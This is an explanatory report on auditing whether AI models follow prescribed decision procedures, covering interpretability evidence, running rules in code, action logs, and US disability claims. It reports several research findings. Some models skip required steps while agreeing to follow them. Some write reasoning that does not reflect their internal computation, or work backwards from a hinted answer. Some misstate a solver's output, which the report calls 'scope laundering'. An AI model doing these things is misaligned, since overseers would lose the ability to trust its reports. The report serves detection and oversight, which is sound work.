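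The best precaution against a model behaving differently when tested is to make tests look like ordinary work. An auditor can take a real file, remove the identifying details, change one fact and submit it through the usual channel among genuine cases. The rest of the file has to be consistent with the change. For example, if the patient now takes oestrogen, her list of medicines should include it. The auditor can also search past decisions for cases where the procedure and the shortcut give different answers, which the model handled when nobody was testing it. If it did much worse on those than on comparable test cases, the test results are not a reliable guide to its normal behaviour.

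### Which requirements these tests can satisfy

Tests on cases where the procedure and a shortcut give different answers are best suited to requirements about a system's results rather than how it reaches them. If a system passes enough of these tests for each important kind of case, and also does well on a random sample of cases, the auditor has good evidence that its results match those of the procedure. The auditor should report the kinds of case tested, the number of each, and the model version and instructions used.

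For a causal requirement, failed tests are more informative than passed ones. If adding oestrogen to a case never changes the recommendation, the system is not applying that criterion, even if its written reasoning mentions it. A pass supports the claim that the method produced the answer, but the auditor still needs logs or evidence from the model's internals.

The tests are more conclusive when a rule concerns which factors counted, as US credit law does. If a lender's rejection letter cites short residence, the auditor can lengthen the residence on the application and see whether the applicant's score rises. The score is a better measure than the final decision because an applicant with two serious problems may still be rejected after the auditor fixes one.

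Testing the model's answers provides no evidence that an organisation has met a record requirement or a responsibility requirement.

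## Examining the computation inside the model

If two procedures give the same answer in every possible case, testing the answers can't show which one a model used, but examining its internal calculations sometimes can. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, an early model with 7 billion parameters, as it followed an instruction to say yes only if a price fell between two limits. A model could do this by comparing the price with each limit, or by finding the midpoint of the range and checking whether the price is close enough to it. Both methods are always right, but they use different intermediate results, which researchers can look for inside the model.

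### Swapping one step between two cases

As a model reads text, each of its layers calculates a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or word fragment. Alpaca has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers can use an *interchange intervention* to test the hypothesis that some part of these activations records whether the price is above the lower limit. They run the model on two prompts, copy that part of the activations from one run into the other, and see what the model answers.

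For example, both prompts might ask whether a price is between $3.50 and $8.50. In the first, the price is $2.00, so the right answer is no. In the second, it is $5.00, which is above the lower limit. If researchers copy the part of the model's internal state that represents "above the lower limit" from the second run into the first, a model that checks each limit separately should now answer yes for $2.00, because $2.00 is also below the upper limit.

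A procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the model if every step corresponds to some part of the activations, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the step. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the formal theory. Researchers usually score a procedure by the share of swaps that produce the answer it predicts. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a procedure that scores 100% describes the network exactly, and one that scores lower describes it only approximately. Wu and colleagues compared four procedures, all of which solve the price task perfectly.

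| Procedure | Best score | Score when the researchers picked the part at random |
|---|---|---|
| Track whether the price is above the lower limit | About 0.85 or higher | About 0.50 |
| Track both limits separately | About 0.85 or higher | About 0.50 |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |
| Treat the range as a single unit | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Alpaca answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so 0.85 is roughly the best score to expect. The swaps are therefore evidence that Alpaca checks the limits rather than using the midpoint method, and accuracy alone could not have distinguished the two.

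Searching the activations for a step can also produce a false match. Researchers don't know in advance where a model stores the step, so they train a mathematical mapping to find it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any procedure. They also got a perfect score on language models whose internal numbers were random and which could not do the task. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only a simple, linear mapping, but such a mapping could miss a step that the model stores in a more complicated way. An auditor who receives a match should ask the researchers to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the match is not evidence that the trained model uses the method.

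### Information that is present but not used

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. It takes far fewer resources than a swap, but it shows only that the information is present. A probe might read a patient's age from the activations because the age is in the file, even if it doesn't affect the recommendation. To show that the model uses the age, researchers have to change the part of the activations that represents it and see whether the recommendation changes as the procedure predicts.

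*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found a large gap between the two kinds of evidence in how Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, adds numbers. In 2,345 + 1,238, for instance, the last digits add up to 13, so the schoolbook method carries 1 into the tens column and gives 3,583. Changing that carry to 0 should change only the tens digit, giving 3,573.

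Probes could read the carries from Olmo's activations. But when Dalton swapped carries between 64 pairs of problems, using the same search technique as the Alpaca study, the finished model gave the predicted answer in only 12.5% of cases. A version from an earlier stage of training did so in 1.6%. Copying whole activations, on another 64 pairs, never produced the predicted answer. An auditor who saw only the probe results might have reported that the model uses the schoolbook method.

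The failed swaps don't prove that the model never carries, either. Dalton notes that the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place, or that the model may spread the carry over many parts. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes a failed swap with a more reassuring explanation. Researchers replaced a model's internal state just before it began its written reasoning, and the intermediate value it then wrote did not change in any of 40 pairs. The model was restating the equation in its chain of thought and calculating from that text, so the written step was part of the actual calculation.

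An auditor could use a few compute-intensive interventions to train a probe that takes little compute to run. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), researchers changed one of the partial products that a model had written while doing long multiplication. If the answer changed, they labelled the case as one where the model followed its working, and otherwise as one where it recalled the answer. They then trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of case. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting correct answers, they looked at cases where the model followed its working but had made an arithmetic mistake in it.

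### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) documents the mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and how it says it adds them. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, with 30 million *features*, components that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as "this number ends in 9". They traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

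To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and the two results together give 95. Neither path is the schoolbook method of carrying that the model described when explaining its answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

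The researchers tested the last-digit path on a different kind of text, an academic citation in which the model had to predict the year. The year was the sum of the journal's volume number, which ended in 6, and the year before the journal was founded, which ended in 9. The model predicted 1995. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses that feature to find the last digit.

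This account also suggests a test that needs no access to the model's internals. If the estimate were "near 89" instead of "near 92", the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, so a faulty estimate should tend to produce answers that are wrong by exactly ten. An auditor could look for that pattern in a system's arithmetic errors, though carrying errors can also produce it.

Other models add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10, which together help to identify 14. Goodfire could change the model's answers by changing these internal values, but had to push them far beyond their normal size. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports a related method in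 three mid-sized models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a finding about one model holds for another.

Sometimes a model uses the expected steps and a shortcut together. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the answer became "Sacramento", so the model had worked out the state first. But they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skipped the state. If a rule required the intermediate step, an auditor would have to decide whether partial reliance on it was enough.

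Internal evidence can also show that a model worked backwards from an answer it was given. Barez and colleagues describe another experiment, in which the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which an intermediate value came out at 0.8, which led to 4. The internal trace showed that it had started from the hint and chosen 0.8 to fit. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the trace confirmed that the model had calculated the root as it claimed. A benefits system could similarly work backwards from a debt figure that an officer had already suggested.

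### When the model settles on an answer

Other researchers have asked, more narrowly, at what point in the written reasoning a model's answer becomes fixed. If the answer is fixed before the model writes a required step, the written step probably didn't determine it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each model at many points in its reasoning and predicted its final answer in three ways: using a probe, forcing the model to answer at once, and asking another model to judge from the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer could often predict the final answer long before it was clear from the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 was internally over 90% confident from the start, but it wrote that it needed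 to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the text-reading model rose as the reasoning went on, with 0 meaning that they rose together. The gap was smaller on harder questions. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.417 on MMLU-Redux to 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it fell from 0.435 to 0.227. This supports the view that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it.

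*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller open models on mathematics, logic and science, using only problems where writing out the reasoning helped. The researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and forced the model to answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. It often came after 13–23% of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

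They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first test also removed all the later text, where the model might have corrected itself. The later text still had some effect, since the answer changed in 28% of runs when the researchers altered half of its numbers.

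In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared internal and written progress step by step in nine open models on seven sets of problems. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model already favoured the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. This figure measures timing, so most of the other 38.1% are not cases where the model favoured one answer internally and wrote a different one. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal answer was already stable and the model kept writing.

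Li and colleagues removed the internal signal from the activations to test whether it affected the model's answers. In one setting, removing it changed whether the answer was right in 55% of cases, but that test used only 20 problems, and they reported the strongest result from several attempts.

These studies disagree about what determines the timing. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more, and Li and colleagues find large differences between sets of problems but no clear difference between their four main models. An auditor would therefore have to measure the timing for the system and task being audited. The auditor may also have to retrain probes, because *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a readout trained on all its test conditions together worked well, but that no single readout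 worked in every new condition without further training.

Settling on an answer early is also limited evidence of a shortcut, because a model could add up a patient's Wells score internally before it writes anything, then write out the same calculation for the reader. The probes in these studies detect the final answer, so they can't distinguish that model from one that guessed from the referral letter.

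### Is this evidence ready for an audit?

Access is the first obstacle. Nearly all of this work used open models, whose weights anyone can download. Scalena and colleagues left out the leading closed models because outsiders cannot examine their internals. To audit a system built on a closed model, an auditor would need the developer's help. Even then, access wouldn't be enough. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) warns that even readable output from these tools needs further validation.

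The effort required depends on the technique. Li and colleagues' whole study used about 200 hours of computing on specialised chips, which a large organisation could afford. Tracing a calculation takes far more human work. Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that understanding one prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At three hours each, tracing the 299 cases needed to support a failure rate below 1% would take about 900 hours, and only about 75 of the traces would be informative. Benefit files are also much longer than a few dozen words, and auditing a five-step procedure requires evidence about each step. Newer tools may be faster, but an auditor should also ask how often they succeed.

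Nobody has established how often these methods give the wrong verdict. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. It found that conclusions about *circuits*, the sets of internal components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, changed with defensible choices about how to do the analysis. Standardising any one of those choices did not solve the problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines and notes that regulators demand transparency without specifying how to achieve it. One way to measure the error rate would be to train some models to use a prescribed method and others to use a shortcut, then ask analysts who haven't been told which is which to identify them.

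Steps that require judgement are even harder to examine. A carry is either 0 or 1, so researchers know what to look for and what should happen when they change it. No one knows what internal state would correspond to giving a specialist's report proper weight, or to finding an actuarial assumption "reasonable". Even if a probe could detect a legal verdict in the activations, it would not show how the model weighed the evidence.

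The medical evidence is similarly limited. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the model's features for pre-eclampsia, it suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. So the diagnosis influenced the question. But this was one textbook case, and the experiment did not test whether the model followed any clinical protocol.

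### Does an audit need internal evidence?

Those who consider internal evidence essential start from the causal requirement, which neither written reasoning nor tests on chosen cases can fully satisfy. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper, argues that laws presume deeper verification than outside auditors have the access to provide. It supports piloting internal auditing, with clear limits on what the pilot could establish. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. Under that definition, only internal evidence could fully confirm that a chain of thought is faithful.

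That standard is stricter than some causal rules require. For US credit law, changing the factors in an application and observing the result may be enough. Evidence from inside the model becomes more important when a rule also prescribes the steps between the facts and the result.

The opposing view is that an organisation can avoid the problem by running those steps in ordinary software outside the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for systems that act in several steps will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting a chain of thought. The opposing view is persuasive for arithmetic and fixed rules, because an auditor doesn't need to know how the model would do a calculation or apply a rule if other software does it.

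The model may still have to decide what to enter into the calculator, such as whether a doctor's letter describes recent surgery. An auditor can compare those decisions with experts' labels, and few rules prescribe how a person must recognise surgery in a letter. The remaining steps are open judgements. Software can't take these over, and researchers know of no internal signal for them. Current techniques for examining models therefore work best on the steps that an organisation could most easily move out of the model.

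For the remaining steps, Barez and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand from the start, rather than opaque models with explanations added later. Researchers have built small language models with simpler internal connections, but these tend to perform worse, and matching an ordinary model's ability would require a much larger model, which is currently impractical. For now, an auditor can reasonably use internal evidence to investigate a specific suspicion about an open model, such as whether it works backwards from a suggested figure, but shouldn't use that evidence to certify a whole procedure.

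## Running the procedure in code and logging every action

An organisation can have a language model read the documents and propose facts, and have ordinary software apply the rule to those facts. Anyone who can read the program can then see how it reached the result, without searching for the rule inside the model.

### How the design works

Matthew Chaplin's benefit debt is an example. If his file doesn't show which days he worked, each payment counts in the fortnight he received it. The model would extract the amount and payment date from each payslip, along with the exact words that support them and the page they came from. If the model quotes the line "Paid 14/08/2014: $473.55", software checks that the line appears in the payslip and contains the amount and date the model recorded. If either check fails, the payslip goes to an officer.

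Fixed code then applies the rule. It counts the days from 7 August, the start of a known benefit fortnight, to the payday, divides by 14 and rounds down. The payday of 14 August is 7 days later, and 7/14 rounds down to 0, so the money belongs to the fortnight that began on 7 August. A payday of 21 August would give 14/14 = 1, which means the next fortnight.

The system stores the payslips, the extracted facts, the version of the rule, the code and the result. An auditor can later repeat the work independently and compare the results, which auditors call *reperformance*. Running the stored code on the stored facts should give exactly the same figure. If it doesn't, the records are incomplete or someone has changed something. But the code will also repeat any bugs it has, so the auditor should calculate some of the debts without it, working from the wording of the statute. Someone who hasn't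 seen the facts the model extracted should also extract them from the payslips again.

### Checking the quotations

*VERA-8B* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a model that looks for audit risks in US company filings. For each risk, the model must give a category, the identifier of a passage, an exact phrase from that passage and a short rationale. Software rejects the output if the category isn't one of the nine permitted, if the passage isn't in the filing, or if the phrase doesn't appear in the passage word for word. The model can abstain when the evidence is too weak. In testing, 3% of its claims were unsupported.

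A word-for-word match establishes that the phrase exists, but not that it supports the claim. A filing that mentions a "material weakness" in a company's financial controls may be describing a current problem, one the company has already fixed, or a general risk in standard wording. Liu and Chen warn that models can attach a genuine quotation to the wrong category. When they built their training examples, they therefore accepted a passage as evidence only if it passed four tests, which they wrote as a product:

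G = q × s × v × (1 − z)

Each letter on the right is 1 or 0. The value of q is 1 if the phrase is an exact quotation, s is 1 if its section and context fit the category, v is 1 if it supports that particular risk, and z is 1 if the passage describes only the past or a problem already fixed. A sentence saying that the company has repaired last year's weakness might pass the first three tests, but it scores 1 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Unresolved conflicts go to a person.

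The payslip example has the same weakness. The benefit rules require gross pay, and a payslip usually shows both gross and net. A model that records the net figure can support it with an accurate quotation, so software should check both the number and its label.

Missing evidence needs its own check. Elkoussy and Perez used a fixed rule to check whether the retrieved files supported each answer. The rule automatically passed refusals, because they contained nothing to verify. When models were told to answer only from retrieved evidence, the two larger ones passed more often, but most of the extra passes were refusals. A benefits system should therefore require a quotation for every fact the calculation needs, and should never treat a missing payslip as zero income.

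### What the code settles

When code calculates the fortnight, an auditor can check directly whether the rule produced the figure. It did if the code received only the checked facts and its result went into the decision unchanged, and the auditor can confirm both from the program and the log.

The model must not have any other way to influence the figure. It could run the calculation with several payment dates and choose among the results, so the log should include every run. It could misstate the result in the letter to the claimant, so software should insert the figure. If an officer has already suggested a debt, the system should hide the suggested amount until the model has extracted the facts, so that the model can't choose facts to fit it.

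Running the procedure in code doesn't establish whether the facts are right or whether the rule applies. If a roster elsewhere in the file shows Chaplin's shifts, the payday rule doesn't apply, and a system that never looks for the roster will use the wrong rule even if its arithmetic is correct. Someone also has to decide whether the roster is reliable. An auditor still needs expert labels and divergent test cases to check these steps and any open judgements.

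### Checklists that do not determine the answer

A simpler design would let the model fill in a checklist and then state the conclusion itself. The checklist may look tidy but have little to do with the conclusion. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain* with twelve publicly downloadable models, on four tasks where a completed form leads to exactly one correct answer. In one task, the model marks a chemistry student's answer against six to eight true-or-false items and then adds up their weights to get a grade.

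The researchers first checked whether each model's conclusion matched its own form. They then edited the form without changing the original question and checked whether the model's new conclusion matched the edited form. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off.

| Task | Form the model fills in | Conclusion matched the form before the edit | Conclusion matched both before and after |
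|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Marking rubric | 83% | 70% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step record of the program's variables | 74% | 16% |

The drop was largest in the programming task, where a capable model can work out the output directly from the program and ignore its own record of the steps. There, the smallest Qwen model lost 13 percentage points after the edit and the largest lost 58. In chemistry grading, where a model needs the rubric to calculate the grade, larger models generally followed the form better. As with a chain of thought, a model is more likely to fill in a checklist without using it when it can reach the answer another way.

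Models generally followed edits that introduced an error into the form more often than edits that corrected one. We would expect the opposite if models ignored edits because the edited form contradicted the evidence. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the corrections came from cases where the model had already filled in the form wrongly, and those may be harder. Still, a doctor who corrects an item on an AI-completed checklist can't assume that the recommendation will change.

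Telling the models to trust the form didn't reliably help. With the strongest wording, Qwen-3 8B's score rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the model to follow edited forms raised its chemistry score to 73%, but its fact-checking score stayed at about 30% even as its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%.

The problem nearly disappeared when Somov and colleagues made models pass the form to a tool that calculated the conclusion. For most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below 3 percentage points, though some small models still had trouble copying the form into the tool. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of doing the calculation in text, but on the programming task they conclude that capable models were bypassing the form. Using a tool removes both problems, so the improvement doesn't show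 how much each contributed. The improvement also follows partly from the design, because the tool's result counted as the model's conclusion. That is a good reason for an organisation to use the design, since the model can no longer ignore the form.

### When a model translates the rule into logic

Someone still has to turn the legal text into code. Asking a language model to do this for each case introduces new errors. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Five models translated a clause and a statement about it into formal logic. A solver program, Z3, then checked whether the translated statements could all be true together.

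If the clause can't be true while the statement is false, the clause guarantees the statement. If the two can't both be true, the clause contradicts it. Otherwise, the clause doesn't settle the matter. For example, one clause limited the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This rules out use for any purpose not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't guarantee. A lawyer might well read the clause as forbidding such use anyway.

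Unstated assumptions like this were common. When the researchers relabelled an existing set of examples by strict logic, 89 of the 109 labels they changed became "not settled". The two annotators agreed on 81% of examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause guaranteed the statement or left it open. A lawyer therefore has to decide which background assumptions the law permits before anyone writes the code.

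Models also added assumptions. In one example, a clause required each party to return materials on request, and the statement to be checked was that the recipient could keep some information afterwards. The translation included permissions and continuing obligations that the clause never mentioned. A solver's answer can follow logically from such additions and still be legally wrong.

Sometimes the translated code didn't run, even after three rounds of repair. The researchers also asked each model to report the solver's result and compared these reports with what Z3 returned.

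| Model | Accuracy of the model's own report | Accuracy when Z3 ran the code | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The models' own reports were more accurate, but models sometimes presented a definite answer as the solver's when the solver had returned "not settled". Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering* and put its rate between 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate is 28.6% if unusable code is left out. This comparison would not reveal a model that guessed the solver's answer correctly without running it. An auditor should check the action log for the solver run and never accept the model's statement that it took place.

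An organisation can avoid many of these errors by having people write and review the rule's code once, then running that code on every case. Where a clause leaves a question open, Wang and colleagues propose that the software find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle it and show them to a lawyer. The lawyer would then answer a specific question, such as whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the system could store the answer with the decision.

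### Files a model says it has opened

Some required steps are actions rather than calculations. An auditor may have to open every invoice, and a caseworker may have to read every medical report. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin studied this kind of instruction across 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. They could open the files one at a time or use a tool that processed them in a batch.

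With the default wording, no model opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions, then used the batch tool each time. Shin describes the task as "read each file individually" but gives the default wording as "check these files", so it's unclear how explicitly that prompt ruled out batching. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini opened every file individually, but Llama 3.3 70B did so for only 10% of files and GPT-4o for none.

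When Shin removed the batch tool, average compliance rose from 0% to about 75%, though two models reached 100% and Llama reached only 24%. Reminding models of the procedure partway through also worked in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it. So the models could generally follow the procedure but took an easier route when one was available. An organisation that requires individual reading should remove the batch tool rather than rely on an instruction.

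Compliance also depended on the kind of step. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, even though that task offered no batch tool. Recorded reasons are therefore poor evidence that a model carried out the other steps. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed text more than doing steps in order.

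Nine people then read the text from 29 sessions without seeing the logs. Fifteen of the sessions were compliant, and the majority of raters identified none of them as compliant. The raters weren't experts, and raters who doubted every session would get this result even if the text contained useful clues. Six language models that judged the same text were right 40–53% of the time on average. Calling every session compliant would have scored about 52%, so this is little evidence of skill. Software that scored the logs agreed with a human reference at least 95% of the time.

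### Can text alone ever reveal the gap?

Shin claims to prove that no reader of the text, human or AI, could ever reliably detect the gap. The proof begins with the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem. If B is what the system did, Y is the text and f(Y) is a reader's verdict on the text, then

I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a reader can't get more information about the system's behaviour out of the text than the text contains. But the theorem doesn't say that the text contains none.

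To reach the stronger conclusion, Shin defines a remainder, D = B − E[B | Y], which is the behaviour minus the best prediction of it from the text. Shin then assumes that D is statistically independent of the text, so no reader can learn anything about D from the text. But a reader could still learn a lot about the behaviour from the prediction that Shin subtracted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models which mention specific details from each file have read the files individually 90% of the time, and models which write vaguely have done so 20% of the time. A reader who notices the difference can judge most sessions correctly. The assumption fails here because the remainder behaves differently in the two groups. If a session either complies or doesn't, the assumption holds only if compliance is equally likely whatever the text says, or if the text reveals it perfectly. The proof therefore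 assumes most of what it sets out to show. Shin argues that the assumption fits the sessions in the study, but then the result would apply only to those sessions and wouldn't establish a limit on every future reader.

An auditor can also use knowledge from outside the text. Shin planted errors in the files to check whether models had examined them. If a model misses an obvious planted error, the auditor has reason to doubt its claim to have read that file. If the model finds the error, that suggests it processed the file, but not that it opened the file separately.

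An AI can write "I read each file individually" whether or not it did. If the rest of the text is the same in both cases, readers can't tell which happened, but checking a log can usually settle the question in seconds.

### Newer evidence, and ways to enforce the steps

Shin worked alone and mostly tested models that are now old, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Schabert and Peters tested newer ones, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5, on business procedures that named the tool for each step. When given the whole procedure at once, the models used at least half of the expected tools in 76–95% of runs. The two studies measure different things, but the newer results suggest that Shin's 0% isn't typical of models with detailed instructions. However, the same models often skipped every verification tool when vetting business customers.

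When models received the procedure one step at a time, only 0.2–0.3% of runs reached the correct answer while using fewer than half of the tools, down from 2.1–4.5%. This approach cost two to three times as much and made the three larger models 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate. Accuracy fell most on procedures with many branches, which Schabert and Peters attribute to models being unable to look ahead. After each step, the model also had to write a structured record of what it had done. The model could have described work it never did, so an auditor should compare these records with the software's own log of tool calls.

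Software can also check each action before it happens. When a tool call broke the procedure, Elkoussy and Perez's program stopped it and warned the model. Average compliance scores rose for five of seven models, with Gemma-4-31B improving from 0.79 to 0.96, and fell slightly for the other two. The program let a model proceed if it repeated the same call after the warning, so a step the law requires needs a firmer block. But under a stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, three models scored lower than they did with no enforcement. Stopping halfway can also do harm, for example if a payment has gone out but the system hasn't recorded it yet.

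Running the procedure in code can't enforce every requirement. Software can block an agent from disclosing a debt before an identity check, but it can't detect that the agent has failed to record a call's outcome until the call is over. That kind of omission has to be found in the finished log.

Training a model to follow the procedure may also help. Shin argues that a gap between a model's words and actions is inevitable when training rewards only text, but accepts that the argument doesn't cover training that rewards actions. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward that depended mainly on whether its tool calls followed the procedure. On their full set of tasks, its average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. The tasks used artificial arithmetic tools, so it's uncertain how well these results would carry over to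 a benefits office.

### What the log must contain

A list of tool names is not enough for reperformance. As Schabert and Peters acknowledge about their own measure, names alone don't show the order of the steps, the inputs, or whether the model used what the tools returned. Elkoussy and Perez record each call's name, inputs, result and position in the sequence, which is a good minimum. To repeat a whole decision, an auditor also needs the material around those calls:

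- **The original documents**, each with a digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents), so that the auditor can tell whether anyone has altered a file since the decision.
- **The exact model version, instructions and settings**, including any text that other software added to the prompt.
- **Every tool call in order**, with its time, full inputs and full result. This includes failed, blocked and repeated calls, and any calls made by scripts or other AI agents that the model started. Otherwise, a single entry such as "process folder" could stand for fifty files that nobody opened individually.
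- **Each extracted fact**, with its supporting quotation, its location and the result of every check. The log should also keep facts that the software rejected, since the model may have tried several values before one passed.
- **The rule and the code that applied it**, with version numbers, the dates when that version of the rule was in force, and the reason for choosing it over any alternative.
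- **The code's output and the decision as issued**, so that the auditor can see whether anything changed between them.
- **Every human change**, with the person's name, the time, the old and new values, and the reason.

The surrounding software should write this log as events happen and store it where the model can't edit it. The organisation has to keep the log for as long as someone can challenge the decision, and restrict who can read it, because benefit and medical files contain sensitive information.

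Even a complete log may show only that a model opened a document, not that the document affected its answer. If that matters, the auditor also needs a counterfactual test, which changes the document's contents and checks whether the answer changes. Before relying on the log for a whole caseload, the auditor should try to rebuild a few decisions from it without the developer's help, because the attempt will usually fail if an input is missing or a version wasn't recorded.

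## Legal and benefit decisions

The US Social Security Administration decides most adult disability claims with a five-step procedure. The agency says it processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. A federal appeals court wrote in 1985 that using this procedure is "not discretionary; it is a regulatory requirement", as quoted in Alexi's *Tolany v. Heckler*. Two claimants can get the same result at different steps, so an auditor who looks only at results can't tell whether a model followed the procedure.

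### The steps and their exits

The official takes the steps in order and stops at the first one that settles the claim.

| Step | Question | When the claim ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the claimant doing "substantial gainful activity" (roughly, significant paid work)? | Yes: not disabled |
| 2 | Is the impairment severe, and does it last long enough? | No: not disabled |
| 3 | Does it meet or equal an entry in the official list of impairments? | Yes: disabled |
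| 4 | Can the claimant still do their past work? | Yes: not disabled |
| 5 | Can the claimant adjust to other work? | Yes: not disabled. No: disabled |

Between steps 3 and 4, the official assesses the claimant's *residual functional capacity*, meaning what the person can still do despite the impairment. The official must use this same assessment at steps 4 and 5. The Code of Federal Regulations also restricts which facts count at each step. Age, education and work experience count at step 5 but not at steps 2 and 3.

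The order has one exception. If a claim gets past step 3 and the file has too little information about past work, the official may skip to step 5 and refuse the claim there. But if it seems the claimant may be unable to adjust to other work, the official must go back and make a finding at step 4. A step 5 decision with no finding about past work is therefore a breach if it approves the claim, but can be lawful if it refuses it.

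The auditor must also confirm that this is the right procedure for the claim. The Social Security Administration's *Sequential Evaluation of Title II and Title XVI Adult Disability Claims* (2024) refers to separate instructions for reviews of existing benefits and for some children's claims. For mental impairments, officials must follow the five steps and also rate the claimant's limitations in four areas, including concentration and dealing with other people.

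### Two claimants, one result

Ruth and Carl, two invented claimants, are both 58. Each has a spinal disorder, a history of warehouse work and a forty-page specialist's report. Ruth's scans and examination meet every criterion for a listed impairment, so she qualifies at step 3. Carl's condition neither meets the listing nor equals it in severity. He qualifies at step 5 because he can no longer do warehouse work and, given his age, education and experience, can't adjust to other work.

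A model that has learned from old case files might approve both claims because older manual workers with bad backs and long reports usually win. Both decisions would be correct, and the model could then write up either one under either step.

The ground matters even more when the agency refuses a claim. Someone who loses at step 2 needs stronger medical evidence, while someone who loses at step 4 may need evidence about how physically demanding a past job was. US courts also generally judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so it usually can't later defend a faulty step 2 refusal by arguing that the claimant would have lost at step 4.

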